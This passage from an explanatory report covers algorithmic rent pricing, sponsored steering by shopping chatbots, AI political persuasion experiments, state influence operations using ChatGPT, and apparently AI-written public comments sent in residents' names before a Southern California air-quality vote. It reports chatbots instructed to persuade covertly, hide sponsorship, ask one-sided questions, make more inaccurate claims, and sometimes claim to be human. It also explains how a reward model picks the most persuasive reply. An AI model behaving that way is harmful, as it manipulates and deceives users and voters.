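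The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025 (Rico 2025). RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' confidential information to recommend rents and, according to ProPublica, to stop surveying landlords to collect it. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, some of the data used to train RealPage's models must be at least a year old, automatic acceptance of recommended rents must stay off unless a landlord turns it on, and a court monitor will check compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

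MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval in May, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, called the case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual.

In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in a separate class action (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the agreement covers people who rented homes priced with the software between October 2018 and November 2025. They have until 29 January 2027 to claim. Those who do nothing get no money and still lose the right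 to sue over the same claims.

The website lists dozens of landlords and property managers as settling defendants, but not RealPage. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, so the case doesn't establish whether the software raised rents or by how much.

States have also collected smaller sums. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports similar agreements between the District of Columbia and two other landlords.

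The case shows one way around Olson's free-riding problem. A tenant who suspects she overpaid by $20 a month won't hire an economist to prove it, but lawyers can bring one case for a whole class of tenants and take their fees from the money recovered. But the remedy is slow. The court approved the settlements about four years after the first renters sued in late 2022. If a million people claim, they will receive an average of less than $360 each after fees.

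It also depended on the landlords having shared data with a common supplier, which could be cited as evidence of an agreement. If each had instead given publicly advertised rents to its own AI model, and all the models had settled on high rents, tenants might have paid just as much without being able to point to an agreement.

### Personalised prices

Bargaining and pricing software can also help a seller charge each customer a different price. Suppose a jacket costs a shop $40, and three customers are willing to pay up to $60, $90 and $120. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $90. It sells two jackets for a $100 profit, the customer willing to pay $120 saves $30, and the customer willing to pay only $60 goes without. If the shop knows each customer's limit, it can charge each of them just under that amount, sell all three jackets and make a profit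 of nearly $150.

The shop takes nearly all the benefit, but not every customer is worse off. The keenest customer loses her $30 saving, while the one who couldn't afford the single price now gets a jacket. A second shop selling the same jacket would force these prices down. Customers have trouble noticing that they are charged different prices, because each sees only her own.

To do this, a seller needs to know what its customers can afford, and the customers' agents may reveal it. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, sellers often asked early about the buyer's budget. Many buyer agents disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the list price. Buyer agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

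In *OMI Urges FTC to Crack Down on Surveillance Pricing*, the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, calls on the Federal Trade Commission to use the full extent of the law against surveillance pricing. The jacket example and the simulations explain why the group is concerned, but they don't show how common personalised pricing is or how much it costs people.

### Whose interests a shopping agent serves

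A company that controls a customer's shopping assistant can profit without changing any prices, by charging sellers to have their products recommended. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well this works. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to promote as "sponsored", but did not tell most of the participants.

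| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

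The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each named as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Chatting by itself made little difference. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the model to persuade. The models praised sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose one when the model also warned about the other books or described them flatly.

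Labels were a weak defence. They lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The instruction to hide the persuasion made it less effective but much harder to detect.

The participants may not have lost anything. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. The sellers of the other books more clearly lost out. The experiment covered one session with free e-books, and people might be more careful when choosing a laptop or a loan.

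An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, describes two pairs of headphones, one more comfortable and the other better on a second feature. If the assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, which is the same for both, a customer who values the second feature most can answer honestly without getting to mention it, and a recommendation based on her answer will look reasonable.

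In Li's simulation, instructing the model to ask such one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. An AI judge found all 20 sampled recommendations consistent with the conversation, so an auditor would need to check the questions as well as the recommendations. But merely telling the model that the platform would benefit from a sale, while asking it to remain helpful, had no effect. The products and customers were artificial, and Li doesn't claim that any real shopping platform does this.

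Customers can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a short prompt that users can add to a request, and it removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models, except when the products were harmful. For those products, the paper argues that educating users won't solve the problem. The prompt also helps only people who suspect a problem and know what to type.

An agent that is loyal to its user can still be influenced by the marketplace. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents chose a product much more often when the marketplace tagged it "Overall Pick", and less often when it was tagged "Sponsored". A marketplace that controls the "Overall Pick" tag can therefore steer agents it doesn't own. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned to exploit such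 biases at consumers' expense.

### Agents as gatekeepers

Steering matters more if a few companies own the agents that most people use. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned of this in November 2026, and *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the argument. AI companies want one assistant to handle a person's shopping, travel, news and dealings with government. If one or a few of them succeed, they could charge sellers high commissions, favour whoever pays and use the personal data they collect to set individual prices. They might also gain political power, because people would depend on them for information and essential services.

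Colville thinks the largest technology companies have a head start, since they can build agents into products that people already use. He counts 29 such products at Google and 18 at Microsoft. He also accepts that the risks are lower in a competitive market, where badly treated customers can leave. His argument therefore depends on whether people will be able to switch. It is too early to tell, because consumer agents have been widely available only since mid-2026.

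Agents could also weaken existing gatekeepers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that an agent can buy from sellers outside the marketplace where a customer started, which gives that marketplace more competition. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts agents controlled by platforms with agents that represent their users. A tenant's own agent could search every listing in the city, while an agent owned by a listings site might show her only the landlords who advertise there.

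Regulators have begun to respond. According to PPC Land, France's competition authority described in an advisory opinion how a market of competing chatbots could become more like a gateway, but it accused no company of breaking the law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already regulates large platforms. In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two dangers: the owner of an operating system could shut out rival agents, or a powerful agent could become a gatekeeper and steer demand.

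The Act addresses the first danger in several ways. Owners of the largest operating systems must let users uninstall agents that aren't essential and must give rival agents the same access to the device as their own agents have. In some cases they must also offer users a choice of agent. How well the Act can address the second danger depends more on whether regulators designate the agent itself as a service it covers.

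In the United States, the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* proposes a different rule, under which policymakers would either require agents to work for their users or make sure that people know when an agent is working for a company. Salvi and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer the first option, since most people still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning. The results also suggest a limit to what switching agents can achieve, because when the chatbot tried to persuade people without labels or concealment, only 22% reported noticing any bias, and customers who notice nothing have no reason to switch.

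## Changing political opinion with AI

A chatbot that can talk people into choosing a sponsored book might also be able to change how they vote. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a model's training and instructions affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. An actor with a small model could therefore persuade people well, so the advantage would not be limited to the companies that own the largest models and the customers they accept. Getting people to listen is harder than building a persuasive model, and the companies behind popular assistants already have an audience.

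### Model size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. An effect of 10 points means people ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

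Hackenburg and colleagues' study had 42,357 individual participants, according to the paper's supplement. The headline figure of 76,977 participants is the number of responses, which is higher because some people took part more than once.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training) added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The increase was similar, at 1.83 points, among open-weight models that the researchers had all post-trained in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the trend nearly disappeared, at 0.32 points with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

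The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for xAI's Grok-3. Outside estimates suggest those two models took about 5 and 12 times as much compute to train as GPT-4o. An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, was the same size but moved opinion by 8.62 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points ahead, which is more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI doesn't publish its post-training methods in detail, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

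*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also ranks some fairly small models among the best persuaders. But the "voters" in its test were copies of another AI model, o4-mini, so the results may not apply to people.

### How a reward model chooses a reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training. They first trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

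A reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's replies, worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, so that it could predict that movement from the conversation so far. In a new conversation, the persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the person sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

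Suppose a landlords' association uses such a system against a proposed rent cap, and a tenant tells it that the cap would protect families like hers. The system could dispute her point, cite figures on housing construction, or ask what she pays now. If people in earlier conversations changed their views most after replies that cited such figures, the system cites them to her, and she never learns that there were other possible replies.

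The method can only choose among the replies it has, so it works best when they differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the expected gain from picking one reply out of 12 is roughly:

gain = accuracy × 1.63 × spread

Here the spread is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the 12 replies, and accuracy is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' real effects. Increasing the number of replies to 20 only raises the 1.63 to 1.87, so generating more replies soon stops helping much. Halving the spread halves the gain, which may be why the reward model added 2.32 points to open-weight models but an average of only 0.63 to the leading closed ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the closed models' replies were too similar.

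Hackenburg and colleagues found that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. A company can ban propaganda on its own service, but not on models that people have downloaded.

Some groups would still have an advantage over others. The researchers built the reward model from GPT-4o and needed tens of thousands of people to report their opinions before and after a conversation. A landlords' association could pay for that more easily than a tenants' group could.

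### Facts, personal details and accuracy

A model's instructions also affect how persuasive it is. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models only to be as persuasive as they could, the average effect was 8.34 points. It rose to 10.60 when they told the models to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

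| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer GPT-4o, same size | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, leading closed models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.26 | 8.3 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Personal details had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people have worried about political messages that target individuals. Some models in the experiments received the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received their age, gender, ideology and party. No method of using this information added more than one point to the persuasive effect. A large database may therefore help an actor less in political persuasion than it helps a landlord in bargaining over rent. However, the experiments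 didn't test what a company could do with years of someone's private messages.

Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But some models became less accurate when instructed to use facts and evidence. With these instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops in accuracy. Using the reward model also made open-weight models slightly less accurate.

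Persuasion seems to have depended more on the number of claims than on whether they were false. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of ones it can state accurately.

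Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal details shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In conversations that used this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained, so a shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points when it could reply to what people said, compared with 6.9 points when it gave them a 200-word message.

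The participants weren't a representative sample of the British public, although weighting the results by age, sex and education made little difference. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain also noted that the researchers paid and briefed the participants, which no real campaign would do. The comparisons between models and methods are therefore more reliable than the absolute size of the effects.

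### Elections and campaign advertisements

A view on a single policy may be easier to change than a choice between two famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether conversations with AI could change such choices before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be polite and rely on facts.

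*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, reports that chatbots shifted Americans' candidate preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the shift remained a month later. People who opposed the model's candidate moved the most. *Studies* (2025), a news report in The Star, gives a shift of almost 4 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model and up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

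Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election took place that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

| Candidate | Country | Increase in share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | United States | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Donald Trump | United States | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
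| Mark Carney | Canada | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Pierre Poilievre | Canada | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski | Poland | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Karol Nawrocki | Poland | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Because the two chatbots argued for opposing candidates, these figures overstate what a campaign would gain by using one when its rival has none. For example, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. Even a shift of that size would be enough to decide a close election if it lasted and the chatbot reached every voter.

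Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris already, which may be why their opinions moved less. Vargiu and Nai report double-digit effects in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which fits this explanation. If opinions on less familiar questions are generally easier to influence, chatbots could matter more in a local vote on a rent cap than in a presidential election.

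Early in 2025, chatbots seemed about as persuasive as the videos campaigns already use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Americans to talk with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watch a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

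Chatbots have since become more persuasive than advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In August 2025, talking to a chatbot raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault kept the minimum wage advertisement from playing, so the researchers used its effect from their earlier study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the samples.

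These numbers measure the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' average shifts on a 100-point scale. A conversation also takes more time than an advertisement, which may explain part of the chatbots' lead.

Some models were more persuasive than others. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Google's Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. Claude models came first and Grok last on both issues. None of these is now a frontier model, and the current ones may be more persuasive. But Anthropic sold the most persuasive model in the test to the public, so people didn't need special access to use it.

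Chen, Kalla and Le did not find that asking models for facts generally makes them more persuasive. They used the instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In 4,790 conversations, they found no clear link between persuasion and citing sources and numbers. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link, though the models may have suggested actions mainly to people who already seemed receptive.

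If the best instructions differ from model to model, a campaign has to find them by testing its own model on real people. Well-funded campaigns can afford far more of these tests than most citizens' groups can.

### Getting people to listen

Before a message can change a voter's mind, the voter has to receive it. Experiments skip this step by paying people to take part, whereas a campaign has to find its audience and hold its attention. Chen and colleagues estimated what this does to the cost of persuasion. The calculation is simple:

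cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their minds

The estimate uses a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, for a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The lasting effect in the experiment was 5 percentage points. People at home pay less attention than paid participants, so the estimate assumes that the real effect would be only 1% as large. One viewer in 2,000 would then change their mind, so each person persuaded would cost $100.

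They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. Two used advertisements on Meta's platforms, one with a $1 reward and one without, and the third used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
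| Meta advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mostly because Chen and colleagues assumed it would keep its full experimental effect, while they cut the advertisement's effect by 99%. The remaining 1% was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they consulted. The median was 14%, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded person. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530.

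The chatbot's estimated effect should probably be discounted less, since people choose to talk to it. But nobody knows how much less, and newer chatbots' lead over advertisements is small compared with this uncertainty. The estimates also treat a change of opinion about tuition fees as if it were a vote.

Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that if Meta showed it to 130 million American adults, it would lead to 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so even a campaign that reached all of them would persuade only 5,500.

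AI may lower the cost of arguing with each voter to a few cents, but campaigns still have to pay for voters' attention, so richer groups keep their advantage. At $50 per voter persuaded, winning over 10,000 voters would cost $500,000, whether the campaign is run by a landlords' association or a tenants' group with the same chatbot. At Prolific's price of $2.39 per conversation, collecting as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used for their reward model would cost about $135,000.

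Many people also dislike the idea of AI outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to judge a planned campaign contact about an issue that mattered to them. They described the contact as coming from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, with the aim of either informing or persuading.

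In both countries, people rated the chatbot as less acceptable and less beneficial than the human, and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact with it and thought worse of the organisation responsible. People disapproved similarly of open attempts to persuade them, even by a human. But the researchers found no consistent sign that people were less willing to talk to the chatbot than to the human.

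People only read about the contact, so they might react differently to a real one. Still, disapproval gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot sometimes claimed to be human and sometimes admitted to being an AI, and it was equally persuasive either way. Concealing a chatbot may therefore make a campaign little more persuasive, but it protects the campaign's reputation unless someone finds out.

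### State-run campaigns

Governments already hide their role in some influence campaigns. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, an OpenAI report of 8 October 2026, described one Russian and one Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed both campaigns' accounts.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they controlled it through an invented person and hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The staff wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to help set up the centre and to produce fake leaked documents. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they also used it to update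 their bosses.

Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also seem to have tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted large numbers of AI-written comments on social media. This is astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Antoniuk reports that the comments drew little attention. (Similar methods can fill a government consultation with fake comments.)

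Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned another set of Russian accounts. Their campaign promoted pro-Russian views through AI-written posts and a fake index of countries' sovereignty (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

These operations had little in common with the experiments. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office tasks and writing in other languages, and they relied on front organisations, unwitting employees and news outlets to reach an audience. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. Official denials prove that a claim attracted attention, but they don't prove that people believed it.

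The known cases may also give a misleading picture. OpenAI could investigate these operators because they used its service. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no usage records with an AI company, and more skilful campaigns are less likely to appear in public reports.

### Owning the assistant

A campaign that buys persuasion has to pay for every conversation, but the owner of a popular assistant doesn't, because people come to it with their own questions, some of them about politics. Most users expect help rather than a campaign message. A single update can also change the answers every user gets.

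Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each of these people had one political conversation, and it had only a hundredth of the lasting effect found in the experiment (the same discount the researchers applied to advertisements), about 60,000 people would change their minds. That is slightly more than in the hypothetical Meta campaign that reached half of American adults, and the companies would pay nothing extra to find these people. This rough estimate assumes that six competing companies all push in the same direction, which is unlikely. However, the number of users has also grown since March 2025.

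Companies can change how persuasive their assistants are, intentionally or not. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to influence politics, but users had no practical way to notice either change. Hackenburg and colleagues needed an experiment with thousands of people to measure both changes.

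Chen, Kalla and Le mention only one conversation, among the thousands in their political persuasion experiments, in which a model refused to argue for its assigned side. The model, Claude, presented both sides instead.

There is some evidence of a possible political slant in widely used models. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may be uneven, but there are other possible explanations, such as differences between the arguments the candidates' campaigns were making.

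All four models in Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment were also better at moving people towards the position Democrats tend to favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two policies by 26.2 percentage points and supporters by 11.8. For Grok 4, the figures were 16.9 and 7.9. However, the models always argued against the participant's existing view, so the two groups contained different people, and opponents may have been easier to persuade.

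Neither result shows how an assistant behaves when nobody has told it to take a side. A model that argues better for one party could still give a balanced answer when a user asks what a rent cap would do. To find out, researchers would have to ask it many ordinary questions and compare its answers with what people on both sides consider fair. They would then have to measure whether any slant changes users' opinions.

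A reputation for bias can limit an AI owner's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message first told people it was biased against their side. That gives companies a commercial reason to appear neutral. It also means politicians can protect a false belief by attacking the assistant that corrects it.

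This limit works only if people suspect they are being steered. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who talked to a persuasive chatbot noticed no bias, and political steering could be just as hard to spot. For example, an assistant might tell a tenant about one study of rent caps and leave out another, and the tenant would need to know about the second study to notice the omission.

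Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require companies to disclose the aims of their post-training, require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and limit political outreach. Limits on outreach would restrain a campaign that pays for conversations, but not a company whose users start the conversations themselves, so disclosure of post-training aims matters more for that company. Outside researchers can test a public assistant's persuasiveness only after people have started using it, as Chen, Kalla and Le did, while its owner can run the same tests before release and choose which version the public gets.

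## AI in lobbying, public comments and the drafting of law

Lobbyists work mainly on sitting officials, who write the rules, whereas super PACs, the committees that spend unlimited sums on US elections, try to persuade voters. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing work that the legislators' own staff have no time for.

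Some of that work is research. A landlords' association might tell a councillor how rent caps affected construction in other cities. It might also write an amendment for her to introduce, or send letters and speakers to a hearing to show her that voters care.

AI makes legal research and drafting cheaper, but a lawyer still has to check the results and a councillor still has to trust the lobbyist who presents them. Lobbyists build that trust over years, and AI doesn't supply it. AI affects letters from the public more, because they are useful as evidence of public concern only if they take effort to write. An official who receives 50 letters can usually infer that 50 people cared enough to write. If software wrote them, she learns much less, and she may not realise it. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon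 says that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", and that AI can reduce the effort to zero.

### The Southern California air-quality vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules set sales targets for electric models, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036. They also imposed a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The agency expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

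Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the messages to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had used it to run the opposition campaign. The agency's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

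The number of messages made the agency's staff suspicious. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the messages. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name. Staff also found several messages under different names that shared one CiviClick email address. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written.

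Some of the messages were therefore probably fake, but nobody knows how many, and the agency drew no firm conclusion. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the share of all the named senders who hadn't sent the message in their name could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The five may also not have been typical, because people who had never written to the agency might be more likely than others to answer, or more likely to delete the question as spam.

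AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick offers AI tools for writing individually worded letters, which are harder to recognise as a campaign than thousands of identical ones. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this case, but Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe him. Clevinger had earlier told a trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each message came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted responded, which a campaign could achieve without AI. Whether AI wrote the messages doesn't settle whether people consented to them, since ordinary mailing software can also put a name on a letter without permission.

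Klink defended the campaign, saying that the agency had explained the costs of its rules badly and that CiviClick informed residents and made it easy for them to object. By his count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. He didn't answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the California Apartment Association, a landlords' group, and the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. These ties don't prove that either client funded the campaign.

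Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the messages almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but he had a reason to exaggerate in an advertisement. The board was under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and an appeals court had already struck down a gas ban in the city of Berkeley. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about costs. Still, the rules would have passed if two members had voted differently, so even a small influence could have decided the result.

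The board sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date for another vote. Campaigners asked prosecutors to investigate. They also published a search tool that lets residents check whether someone commented in their name, as CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* describes. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to open one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

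Their request also covered a campaign against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, which used a rival platform, Speak4. Ten people told reporters they had never sent the comments submitted under their names. CiviClick also worked on a campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails supporting the pipeline and discovered that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written.

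### Whether officials can tell

The staff in California became suspicious because they received so many messages at once. A single well-written letter gives an official much less reason for doubt. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 letters to over 7,000 US state legislators. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote about half of them, and people wrote the rest. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that legislators answered the AI-written letters almost as often as the others, with a difference of less than two percentage points.

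Kreps and Kriner measured replies, not votes, and a legislator's assistant can send a polite reply without mentioning the letter to the legislator. Still, the replies suggest that most offices treated the letters as genuine. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3, so their letters should be harder to distinguish from a constituent's.

Officials could respond by giving all letters less weight, but that would hurt the people who write their own. Plummer argues in Planning Magazine that the more comments AI produces, the less credible every comment becomes. A campaign against a popular rule could therefore benefit from flooding an agency with messages even if nobody believed them. Supporters of the Southern California rules also sent thousands of comments, which lose value if the board stops trusting the comments it receives.

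### Safeguards for public comment

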